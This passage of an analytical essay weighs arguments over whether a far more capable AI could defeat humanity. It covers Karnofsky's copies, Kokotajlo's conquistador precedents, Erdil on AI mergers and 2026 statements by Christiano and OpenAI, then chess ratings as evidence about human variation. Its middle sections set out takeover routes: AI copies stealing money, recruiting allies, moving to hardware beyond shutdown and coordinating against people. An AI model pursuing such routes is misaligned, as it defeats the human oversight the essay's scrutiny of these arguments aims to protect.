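This is a good answer to the demand for a detailed plan. But we are confident that the grandmaster will win because we have seen a huge number of games between strong and weak players. Those players also start with the same pieces and follow rules that neither can change. We have no such record of contests between a machine and a civilisation that owns the machine's power supply. Our failure to foresee the winning plan is therefore not evidence for or against the claim.

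The argument also requires that AI can become much more capable than humans. The first key point in *The Problem* is that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. Chess programs have shown this for chess, and AI systems have now gone beyond what human mathematicians had managed on several famous problems. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both examples and still doubt that AI can do much better than the best humans at politics or persuasion. To win, the machine would need a large advantage in at least one activity that can bring control, and people would have to be unable to stop it from gaining control that way.

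Yudkowsky adds that the machine needn't hate people to kill them. In an interview quoted in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he says that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. The ants die because they are in the way and can't do anything about it. However, a vast lead in intelligence doesn't bring complete control, because a species that can't stop a project can still be very hard to eliminate. The United States began trying to eradicate imported fire ants in the 1950s, and it still has them.

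### Humans and chimpanzees

The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is wider than the gaps among people. *AI can win a conflict against us* argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter. Chimpanzees are physically stronger, but we would defeat them even if they all banded together and were as numerous as we are. Intelligence here includes any trait that helps an agent make effective decisions, so social skill counts as much as solving puzzles.

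Chimpanzees are a better test than Grace's elephants and gnats, because their interests do conflict with ours. We want land for farms, mines and roads, and they need forest. People alone decide how much forest remains.

Humans' advantage over chimpanzees depends heavily on accumulated culture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the power of an individual brain. But chimpanzees couldn't use a library or a factory if we gave them one, and a machine that could use human culture in ways no person can might have a similar advantage over us.

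The comparison has other weaknesses. Chimpanzees didn't know they were competing with humans and couldn't have agreed on a response. Humans build AI systems and supply their electricity, and they can discuss the danger in advance, inspect the systems and decide whether to run them. The human rise is also a single case, so we can't infer from it how often a cognitive advantage ends in domination or whether an opponent warned in advance could prevent it.

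### Soares's ribosomes

A machine with very little property might still gain power quickly if there were some powerful technology that no one had yet been clever enough to design. In a brief 2022 reply to Grace, Soares wrote that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are tiny structures in cells that follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions.

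The abilities Soares has in mind are "cognition-bound" because a lack of understanding is the main thing holding people back. Nature already provides machinery that builds complicated devices out of cheap materials, and companies already make DNA to order. But nobody knows how to write the instructions for most of the devices this machinery could in principle build. A mind that could work out those instructions might get very powerful technology without first owning an industrial economy.

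Ribosomes show that such machinery is physically possible, but not that thought alone is enough to exploit it, because evolution found its designs through billions of years of trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaFold programs learned to predict the shapes of proteins extremely well, which suggests that a lot of biological design can be done by computation. But they learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than people do, but if it still needed many, it would need laboratories, time and people willing to help, which it is supposed to lack at the start.

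Grace also finds it implausible at first sight that a machine could rapidly destroy the world, since nothing has ever done so. Byrnes replies that small teams, perhaps even individuals, could already cause several deadly epidemics at once, yet nobody is doing this. He infers that hardly anyone competent is trying to destroy the world, so the lack of successful attempts is weak evidence that it is difficult. But destroying a civilisation is different from ruling one, and a system that still needed people to maintain its hardware would have a reason to keep them alive.

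### Copies, speed and numbers

Holden Karnofsky, an analyst and former head of a large philanthropic foundation, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each had only roughly human abilities. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained one would already own enough hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky roughly estimated that the hardware could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

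The inputs to this estimate are very uncertain, but suppose training takes 10³⁰ basic operations and each running copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, one copy would need about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations. The computation used for training could therefore run roughly 320 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, it could run about 3 million, still thirty times the Manhattan Project's workforce.

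The developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. With the first set of figures, and if the hardware allows it, 32 million copies could each do ten years' thinking in one year, and they wouldn't need to sleep. Byrnes thinks the world already has more than enough graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, to support AIs capable of overpowering humanity.

Like Byrnes's point about copying, this argument avoids many of Grace's objections to a single clever machine. It also relies much less on individual intelligence. If 320 million ordinary minds won because of their number, speed and loyalty to one another, that would show that machines can be dangerous, but not that a more intelligent agent beats a better-resourced one, because large amounts of computation are also a resource.

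The copies would start without bodies or legal control of the computers they run on. Karnofsky thinks they could earn or steal money, recruit human allies and move to hardware that people couldn't easily shut down. These steps seem possible, but the copies would have to act together and avoid early discovery. If a workforce of several hundred million copies did only what its owners wanted, it would make those owners very powerful but wouldn't take over on its own behalf.

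### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes three cases in which a small group defeated a far larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell within about two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with small Portuguese forces between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal considerable control over Indian Ocean trade.

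Kokotajlo thinks an AI system might take over in a similar way, with a moderate advantage in technology and strategy and only a tiny share of the world's resources. The conquerors exploited local rivalries, seized leaders and used one success to gain the means for the next, without first becoming richer or more numerous than their opponents.

Disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success in the Americas. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, and the fight to succeed him became a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Cortés had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, especially from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. The Spaniards also had steel, horses and guns, and the Portuguese had ships carrying heavy cannon.

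Afonso's campaigns partly answer the objection about disease, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. The role of local allies also fits Kokotajlo's argument fairly well, because Cortés won them over after he arrived, and an AI system might recruit human factions in the same way. The objection about superior technology is stronger. An AI system might eventually invent better weapons, but Cortés brought his with him, and he could get reinforcements from a state that was still intact.

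These three expeditions are also famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survivors of his expedition reached Spanish territory in Mexico. There is also no reason to think the conquistadors had higher general intelligence than the people they conquered. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a side with far more people and wealth can lose quickly, but weak evidence that an opponent's greater intelligence would make it lose.

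### Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace

The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein think Grace focuses on the wrong system. Her argument is about AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and they agree that such a system might not be able to defeat humanity. But they expect people to keep building more capable systems until some can overpower us, so they think the important question is whether any level of capability developers can reach would be enough.

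Jenner and Treutlein have two reasons for expecting AI development to continue. Some things people want, such as preventing all disease, are extremely difficult. Competition also makes goals harder over time. For example, a political party might begin with an AI system that places advertisements well enough to win an election, but once the other party has one too, winning requires a better system. Jenner and Treutlein think people will eventually want AI to do things harder than disempowering humanity, and will build systems that can do them.

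Grace suggested that people would stop building more capable systems if the results were bad. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't usually deploy something they know to be disastrous, but they worry that the damage might go unnoticed for a long time, or that safety methods might work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly.

Jenner and Treutlein also answer the doubt about headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. A takeover requires AI to be better at taking over than people are at preventing it, not to have large advantages at most tasks. They believe there is plenty of headroom for this, but they mostly assert it because they expect their readers to agree. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, so this claim needs more support than they give it.

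One reader objected that the level needed for takeover will rise too. Some system could presumably conquer the world of 2022, but by the time it exists, people will have more experience controlling AI, and other AI systems may help them. The reader compared this to the history of soldiers. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword and shield, and a modern force even smaller than Pizarro's could probably have beaten the Incas. But no single soldier can take over the world today, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Even military coups often fail, partly because the plotters can't trust one another.

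One of the pair replied that defences would improve, but expected AI to improve faster than people's ability to handle it, since human improvement probably has limits. The more important part of the objection was help from other AI systems. Whether that help works depends on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge claims too hard to check alone. The respondent acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make such methods work well enough.

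It also described how humans could lose control without a coup. AI systems might run more and more of the economy while obeying the law, at least as far as people noticed. Humans would still legally own everything but find it increasingly hard to get the outcomes they wanted. The reader was less troubled by this, because people already deal with corporations and states that can outwit them, and most live better than their Stone Age ancestors did. Still, the reader accepted that a great deal could be lost if humans became steadily less able to shape the future.

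It is fairer to compare a future machine with the humans of its own time, including whatever AI systems they can trust, than with today's unaided humans, a comparison that will nearly always favour the machine. The machine's lead may be small if those systems are loyal and almost as capable as it is. But if people can't tell which systems are loyal, their AI allies may help the machine instead.

### Erdil on coordination

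The researcher Ege Erdil thinks Grace pays too little attention to how much more easily AIs could cooperate than people can. In a 2022 discussion of her essay with Ronny Fernandez, he responded to her point that the argument for AI risk would apply equally to corporations by saying that corporations coordinate badly, even internally. He said that departments and employees have their own aims, so a corporation doesn't really maximise profit, and that corporations are even worse at coordinating with each other.

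AIs might be able to solve this problem by merging. Suppose two equally strong systems have different goals. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, so each can expect 40 per cent of the original total. If they instead create a successor that gives equal weight to both goals, each can expect the equivalent of 50 per cent. Both should prefer the merger, as long as each can be sure the successor will do what they agreed.

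Fernandez questioned that last condition. Large neural networks may be as opaque to themselves as human brains are to us, so neither system could prove its goals or what the successor would do. If machine learning were the only way to create the successor, the two systems would have the same trouble people have giving AI the right goals. Erdil thought they might find it easier, because an AI may know what process produced it and be able to repeat that process, whereas people can't reproduce their own values in a machine.

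If Erdil is right, the comparison with soldiers is much less reassuring, because distrust among the plotters would no longer protect everyone else. On his argument, many moderately capable AIs that could make reliable agreements might defeat a larger human population that couldn't, even if no single AI were much more intelligent than a person. Erdil nevertheless said he was less worried about AI than Grace was, for reasons other than the ones she gives.

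### Statements from late 2026

Some of the people now most worried about the danger of a large lead hold positions at AI companies or in the bodies that oversee them. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind modern chatbots, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In the first of his Hinton Lectures that November, printed in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the president of the United States, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

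Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still thinks the risk is exceptionally high. He said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number. In September he estimated a 4 per cent chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15 per cent chance within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

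He expects the machines to have several advantages at once. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said in his second lecture that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He discussed hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons as ways they might overpower people. This scenario combines Yudkowsky's large lead in ability with Karnofsky's large numbers. If these machines won, it would be hard to say how much of the victory came from intelligence.

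Christiano expects the lead to open quickly because AI may soon do most AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He pointed to mathematics, where he judged that AI had brought more progress in October 2026 than in the previous decade. AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two in three, up from one in two a couple of months earlier, and described the data behind the estimate as low-confidence.

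On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". He and Brockman would apply the limits even to a system with exactly the goals its developers intended, so they treat the size of the lead as a danger in itself.

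Altman and Brockman's wording is much more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares's. They say that humans might lose control and that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. They also have a commercial reason to want common rules. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models to improve safety and security, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as an argument for shared standards.

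Any such limit needs a way to measure the lead. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests, and call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Unlike IQ, perplexity doesn't depend on how other people score, so it can still measure improvement after a model has passed every human. But nobody knows how far perplexity would have to fall before a model could outwit a government, or whether any reduction would be enough.

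## What the spread of chess ratings shows about human variation

If Yudkowsky is right that all humans are close in intelligence compared with the range of possible minds, the modest success of clever people is weak evidence of what a far more intelligent machine could do. Grace expected this objection and answered it with chess ratings. Her answer is brief, but her evidence about earnings, politicians and Mensa depends on it.

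### Grace's argument from chess

Written out in full, her reasoning goes like this:

1. If humans were nearly identical in ability, they would have similar fortunes even if ability mattered enormously. The ordinary lives of clever people would then prove nothing.
2. The best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 Elo points.
3. An amateur and a player who picks legal moves at random differ by perhaps 400 to 2,800 points.
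4. The human range is therefore large compared with the space below it, so humans are not nearly identical in ability.
5. If ability were an overwhelming advantage, we should see its effects in human affairs, and we mostly don't.

Grace is working from memory, and her figure for random play comes from widely varying guesses on a question-and-answer site for chess players. If the amateur in the comparison is also the worst player, the human range covers 83 per cent of the distance from random play to the world champion on the lowest guess, and 42 per cent on the highest. If the amateur is somewhat better than the worst player, the human share is larger. Even 42 per cent is far from "nearly identical", so the argument holds for chess despite the unreliable numbers.

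### Skill or general intelligence

One commenter objected that the essay begins with evidence about general intelligence, drawn from earnings, politicians and Mensa, and then switches to chess ratings, which measure a trained skill. The commenter thought the gap between the best and worst players is due more to practice than to general intelligence. Grace uses the word "competence" for both general intelligence and chess skill, which makes the switch easy to miss.

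The argument has a problem whichever meaning of "ability" we use consistently. If it means domain-specific skill, people certainly differ a great deal, but skill also brings huge advantages, so we do see its effects in human affairs. A grandmaster beats a beginner practically every time, and the reader expected elected representatives to be vastly better at politics than the median human.

If "ability" means general intelligence throughout, Grace can still say that its effects on success look modest, but then chess ratings don't show that people differ much in it. Finding out would require comparing players who have practised equally but differ greatly in general intelligence.

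Such a comparison could matter a lot, because the overall spread of ratings could look the same whether intelligence has a large or a small effect. In a hypothetical example, if players with IQs of 70 and 130 ended up 600 points apart after the same training, the higher-rated player would score about 97 per cent against the other, and human differences in general intelligence would be large enough to decide contests. If they ended up 60 points apart, the higher-rated player would score about 59 per cent, and nearly all of the 2,000-point spread would have to come from something else.

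The objection seems correct, and it removes the support that chess was supposed to give Grace's evidence. People may still differ substantially in general intelligence, but chess ratings alone can't show whether they do. Comparing people with equal practice isn't perfectly neutral either, since people who learn quickly may practise more because they enjoy the results.

### How widely players differ

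Grace's 2,000 points match the range AI Impacts gives, from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. FIDE's official scale is narrower because its 2024 revision raised the lowest published rating from 1000 to 1400. In June 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the list with 2841, according to chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players*, so the official range was about 1,440 points.

The difference between the best and the worst is also a poor measure of how much people vary, because it grows with the number of people. If a trait follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. *Anyone for chess?* (2026), a statistical study of ratings above high thresholds, points out that such extremes often depend more on the standard deviation than on the number of people. For example, it says the tallest Dutch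 people shouldn't be much taller than the tallest Norwegians merely because there are three times as many Dutch.

FIDE ratings roughly follow a bell curve. *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011) found that the curve was a good first approximation, with the true standard deviation 7 to 15 points larger than the fitted one. The number of players falls quickly towards the top. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) reports that FIDE's January 2009 list had 21,079 players above 2200, about 1,100 who had reached 2500, and only 32 above 2700.

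*Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess program, put a rating of 2300 at about the top 5.3 per cent of rated tournament players, 2400 at the top 2.2 per cent and 2500 at the top 0.68 per cent. A bell curve through those three points has a mean of about 1920 and a standard deviation of about 235. These estimates are rough because they use only the top twentieth of players, and because the paper attached its percentages to titles such as grandmaster, which people keep for life even if their ratings fall.

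Online players are more varied. On Lichess, a large free chess site, about 518,000 people played rapid games (roughly ten minutes or more per player) in one week, and their median rating was around 1430. A forum post, *Rating/Percentile distribution of different time controls*, puts a rapid rating of 2200 at the 98th percentile. If we again assume a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 375.

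A player one standard deviation above the average would therefore score about 79 per cent against the average FIDE player, and about 90 per cent against the average Lichess player if Lichess ratings worked exactly like Elo ratings. The difference makes sense because FIDE tournament players are usually keener and more experienced than casual online players. The spread also depends on the type of game, even on a single site. In the same forum post, a rating of 2200 is only at the 93rd percentile in bullet chess, where players have a minute or two for the whole game.

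### People without ratings

*Chess Statistics Today* (Friedel, 2025) reports that FIDE's June 2025 rating list for standard (slow) chess had 502,209 players, about one in every 16,000 people in the world. Many listed players no longer compete, and chessstats.app counted 297,286 active players a year later.

Who appears on the rating list depends a lot on custom. India and China have populations of about the same size, but Friedel reports that India had about 32,500 rated players and China only about 658 active ones. This is because people in China mostly play xiangqi, a different game that also descends from older forms of chess. China's low count is therefore not evidence that it lacks people with a talent for board games.

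It isn't clear what rating the worst human would have. Neither the median human nor the worst plays chess, so both are at the level of not knowing the rules. In an online debate about Yudkowsky's scale, one participant tried to avoid this problem by imagining that all non-players played casually for a month. The participant guessed that the worst person would then have a rating near 0, the median person about 800 and Carlsen 2850.

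The published spread of ratings is too narrow as a measure of human chess skill because it leaves out people who barely play. It is probably too wide as a measure of human aptitude for chess, because the people on the list have had very different amounts of training.

### Random play and perfect play

Grace compares the human range with the space below it, so the distance from an amateur to random play matters. Her guess for that distance runs from 400 to 2,800 points. At 400 points, the random player would score about one point in every eleven games against the amateur, and at 2,800 points, about one in every ten million.

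Direct play could never confirm the higher figure. The usual remedy is to connect the two players through a chain of intermediate ones, such as programs that sometimes make random moves. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) points out that this assumes the logarithms of the odds add up along the chain. If Ann's odds against Ben are 10 to 1, and Ben's against Cal are 10 to 1, then under the Elo model Ann's odds against Cal must be 100 to 1, a gap of 800 points.

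Real players' results may not follow this pattern. Ann's odds against Cal could be 50 to 1, a gap of 680 points, or 1,000 to 1, a gap of 1,200. In both cases the players' ranking is clear, but the size of the gap between Ann and Cal depends on whether we measure it directly or through Ben. *On the Limitations of Elo* shows that the model can even put players in the wrong order when their results fit a consistent ranking. Measuring the gap between random play and an amateur through intermediate players would take several comparisons, and the errors could accumulate.

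A player who tried to lose would do worse than one who moved at random, so random play isn't the bottom of the scale. It is a convenient reference point, but a different one would change the share of the scale that humans occupy.

The top of the scale is also uncertain. Estimates for recent versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, are around 3640, about 800 points above Carlsen. At that gap, Carlsen would be expected to score roughly one point in a hundred games. But *Giraffe* warned in 2015 that computers and humans with FIDE ratings had not played each other enough for their ratings to be compared accurately. People have had little reason to arrange more games since, because the result is no longer in doubt.

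Those 800 points may also understate how much better than humans a program can be. Two players who make almost no mistakes will nearly always draw, and further improvement hardly affects their results, so ratings could level off while play kept improving.

Some games do have a natural reference point. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and a program can play perfectly on small boards. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) therefore set perfect play at zero and measured every other player's distance below it. Nobody has a perfect chess player, so we don't know how much of the range from the worst to the best possible chess humans can reach.

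### Twice as large or 133 times as large

In the same debate about Yudkowsky's scale, one writer claimed that the gap in chess ability between Carlsen and the median human was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a dumb one. Another replied that it was less than twice as large. Both used the same ratings, with about 0 for the dumb human, 1000 for the median and 2850 for Carlsen.

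The first writer measured each gap by how many times more points the better player would score in games between the two. Every 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a gap of 1,000 rating points gives 10^2.5, or about 316 to 1. Carlsen's lead of 1,850 rating points over the median gives 10^4.625, or about 42,000 to 1. By this measure, Carlsen's lead is 133 times as large as the 1,000-point gap.

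The second writer compared 1,850 points with 1,000, which makes the top gap 1.85 times as large as the bottom one. This writer pointed out that the other measure makes the top gap over a hundred times as large, even though two copies of the bottom gap would not fit inside it. Someone as far above the median as the median is above the dumb player would be rated 2000. Someone the same distance above that would be rated 3000 and would be better than Carlsen.

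The second way of measuring is better for drawing minds on a line, as Yudkowsky does, because distances on a line have to add up. It also fits how we talk about improvement. If a player gains 50 points from solving puzzles and then 50 from studying openings, we naturally say that the two together brought twice the improvement of either one. But the scales are just different ways to describe results, so we can't conclude from either that Carlsen has 1.85 times, or 133 times, as much of some mental quantity.

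The Elo scale measures differences in skill relative to luck, meaning the variation in a player's performance from game to game. *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015) explains that Elo assumed this variation has a standard deviation of 200 points for every player. A spread of 2,000 points is therefore ten times the typical variation in one player's performance. If the game involved less luck, the same people's ratings would be further apart.

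Lengthening the contest would widen the spread of ratings without making anyone more skilful or more intelligent. If there are no draws, a player rated 100 points above an opponent wins 64 per cent of single games and about 81 per cent of best-of-nine matches. If we treated each match as one game and calculated ratings from the results, the two players would be about 250 points apart. A spread of 2,000 points, built up from steps of 100, would become a spread of about 5,000.

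The spread can look small on a different scale. *Game Intelligence* (2023) converted a chess score for slightly more than a million Lichess players to the IQ scale, where the mean is 100. If we did the same to FIDE ratings, using the rough mean and standard deviation above, Carlsen's 2841 would become about 159. His lead over the average player would be about 59 points instead of more than 900, though his standing among players would be the same.

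Ratings are still useful. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story about a conceited club player, defends them against the complaint that no single number can capture a style of play. The club player, Mr Humman, thinks he has a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master, and another character tells him that this would require a rating of about 2330. She explains that Elo ratings don't assume anyone has a single number inside their head. They work because one player is usually better than another in most of the positions they reach, so the many small differences mostly favour the same player.

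Mr Humman puts his losses down to luck because he doesn't understand why he loses. The story suggests that people may fail to recognise intelligence far above their own for the same reason. That is a fair warning against judging the width of the human range by how wide it feels. But the ratings can show that Mr Humman is wrong only because thousands of other games connect him to the master, and we have no comparable set of results for minds in general.

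### The human range outside chess

AI Impacts looked for large differences between people in other activities. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a very hard math contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

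Most of these people were already above average at what they were doing, so humanity as a whole presumably varies more. But the Putnam result depends heavily on how hard the questions were. On an easier exam, nearly everyone would have scored some marks, and the ratio between the top and bottom scores would have been much smaller. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the variation in these examples comes from general cognitive ability rather than from learning or non-cognitive traits. The objection to Grace's use of chess applies to most of these examples too.

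The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed a widely used IQ test for adults, reached a very different conclusion in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He focused on abilities with a true zero, where it makes sense to say that one person has twice as much as another. When he compared roughly the best and the worst in a thousand people, the best were surprisingly often only two or three times as good.

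Most people can repeat about four or five digits backwards, and few differ from that by much. But people who train in memory techniques can learn to recall hundreds of digits. Practice can therefore create differences far larger than the ones people start with, as the reader suspected about chess.

Wechsler's narrow ratios and Shockley's wide ones can both be right. If a scientist's output is the product of five separate traits, such as having ideas, working hard and writing clearly, then somebody with 2.5 times as much of each trait as a colleague would produce 2.5⁵, or about 98, times as much work. People could therefore be similar in every basic capacity and still differ greatly in what they achieve.

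This makes Grace's claim that humans aren't nearly identical harder to assess. Small differences in basic capacities would fit Yudkowsky's picture of humans crowded together on the intelligence scale, while large differences in achievement would fit Grace's. Assessing the argument about AI would require a measure that tracks success in a struggle for control, which nobody has for humans, let alone for machines.

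Comparisons with other animals have the same problem. In a 1960s experiment on learning to pick the odd one out, monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the children and the best humans is a little smaller than the gap between the children and the monkeys when measured by subtraction (622 trials against 710), but far larger when measured by division, since the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans and the monkeys only about twice as many as the children. The task usefully tests how fast everyone learns something new rather than how much they have already practised, but small children are a poor substitute for the least able adults.

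### Harmful mutations

AI Impacts concludes that the human range is probably large relative to the space below it, but warns against inferring much from this. Every generation acquires new genetic mutations, a few of them harmful. Natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so people carry different numbers of them. If these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence.

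The amount of variation then depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them, not on how hard it would be to improve a healthy brain. So we should expect people to differ noticeably in intelligence whether better minds are easy to build or almost impossible.

The warning weakens Grace's argument less than it weakens arguments about the speed of AI progress. Grace's argument requires people to differ in intelligence, which they do even if mutations cause the difference. If intelligence gave an overwhelming advantage, people with fewer harmful mutations should still have that advantage. But the variation among people doesn't show how far above Einstein a machine could get, or how much work it would take to go from average to brilliant.

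### How long machines took to cross the human range

Grace adds that computers reached amateur level at chess in the 1950s, roughly when research began, and world-champion level only in 1997. If human players were all close in skill, one might expect computers to have passed them all within a short time.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that this took about 49 years. The period starts in 1957 with a program by Alex Bernstein, rated about 800, which may have been the first to play complete games. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, while the best human, Garry Kasparov, was at 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but a single match win doesn't establish a higher rating.

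Both dates are uncertain. The rating for 1957 comes from a chart in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find his source. The later date relies on comparing a computer rating list with a human one, and the ratings may not be comparable. Still, even if each date were off by several years, machines would still have taken decades to cross the human range. In checkers, they took about 40 years to go from a program that could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952 to one that beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they took only two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to that of the best, though this covers just the top of the human range.

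Machines gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. After passing the best human, they gained about 47 points a year, judging by the best program on the Swedish list, which had reached 3558 by July 2020. On these figures, the pace changed little when machines left the human range, so the human maximum doesn't seem to have been a barrier or a turning point.

The time machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast they improve as well as on how wide the range is, so a crossing time of 49 years does not by itself show that the range is wide. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random play and, using thousands of specialised chips, overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of training, passing every human level on the way. The human range was as wide as before, but DeepMind had a better method and much more computing power.

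For software, the best-known measure tracks the speed of AI progress rather than a completed crossing of the human range. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. The best model at that time had a horizon of about an hour.

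METR's time horizons can't be compared directly with the 49 years for chess, because a time horizon isn't a position in the human range. The same programmer might do a one-hour job and then one that takes a week. METR's figures show how quickly the machines were improving, but a crossing time also depends on how wide the human range is.

Even if we knew the crossing time for software, we couldn't use it to judge whether programmers are more alike than chess players, because companies have spent far more on AI that writes software than anyone spent on computer chess. Crossing times do show how much warning people had that machines were catching up, which for chess was about half a century.

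## How much of chess skill comes from practice and how much from intelligence

Comparing players with equal practice but very different intelligence would test the objection to Grace's use of chess. Very few studies come close to this comparison, and most look at intelligence or practice separately.

Chess skill correlates modestly with IQ, though the correlation is harder to interpret than it looks. In 2007 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, the best-known defender of practice, wrote with two co-authors in the *Harvard Business Review* that "there is no correlation between IQ and expert performance" in fields such as chess and music, which was too strong a claim, at least for chess.

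### Intelligence tests and chess skill

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, examined Ericsson's claim with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. They went through 2,287 articles and found 19 usable studies, with 1,779 people in 26 separate samples. Tests of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had an average correlation of 0.24 with chess skill. The average was 0.25 for short-term memory, 0.24 for processing speed, and 0.22 for vocabulary and general knowledge. The overall average was 0.24, so a typical test shared about 6 per cent of its variance with chess skill.

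In 2018 Burgoyne and colleagues published a correction. Many of the studies had measured the same people several times, and the team had misapplied the formula that stops such results from counting too heavily. The corrected average correlation is 0.22. The correlations for knowledge and processing speed are no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could fairly easily have produced them. Those for fluid reasoning and memory remain significant.

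Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.10 between chess skill and full-scale IQ, the overall score from a complete set of tests, with a plausible range from −0.19 to 0.38. This is surprising because full-scale IQ should be the best single measure of general intelligence. But the average is based on only six correlations, and one of them, from a group of elite children, was −0.51. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24, in line with the other results. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that general intelligence matters less than its parts.

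The meta-analysis gives little support to the common belief that chess players need an exceptional ability to picture the board. Scores on visual and spatial tests correlated with chess skill at only 0.13, compared with 0.19 for verbal tests and 0.35 for numerical ones. Among players with official rankings, the visual and spatial correlation was 0.05, which is practically zero.

Fluid reasoning correlated more strongly with chess skill among young people (0.32) than among adults (0.11), and more strongly among unranked players (0.32) than among ranked ones (0.14). Ericsson had predicted something like this. He argued that beginners have to work out what to do, whereas experts have built up so much knowledge of chess that general reasoning ability hardly matters.

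The comparison can't confirm his explanation, though, because the adults and the young people also differed in skill and in how it was measured. All the adults were ranked, and most of the young people weren't. The studies of ranked players used their ratings, while those of unranked players nearly always used a short chess test, such as choosing the best move in a position. When Burgoyne and colleagues looked only at ranked players, the correlation was 0.27 for the young and 0.11 for adults, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

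Results vary a great deal between studies. One that covered a wide range of tournament players found a correlation of 0.35 between full-scale IQ and rating. Another found almost no correlation, but it had only 25 participants. A 1927 study found no difference in general intelligence between eight grandmasters and people who didn't play chess, but eight grandmasters are far too few to settle the question.

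### The hours it takes to become a master

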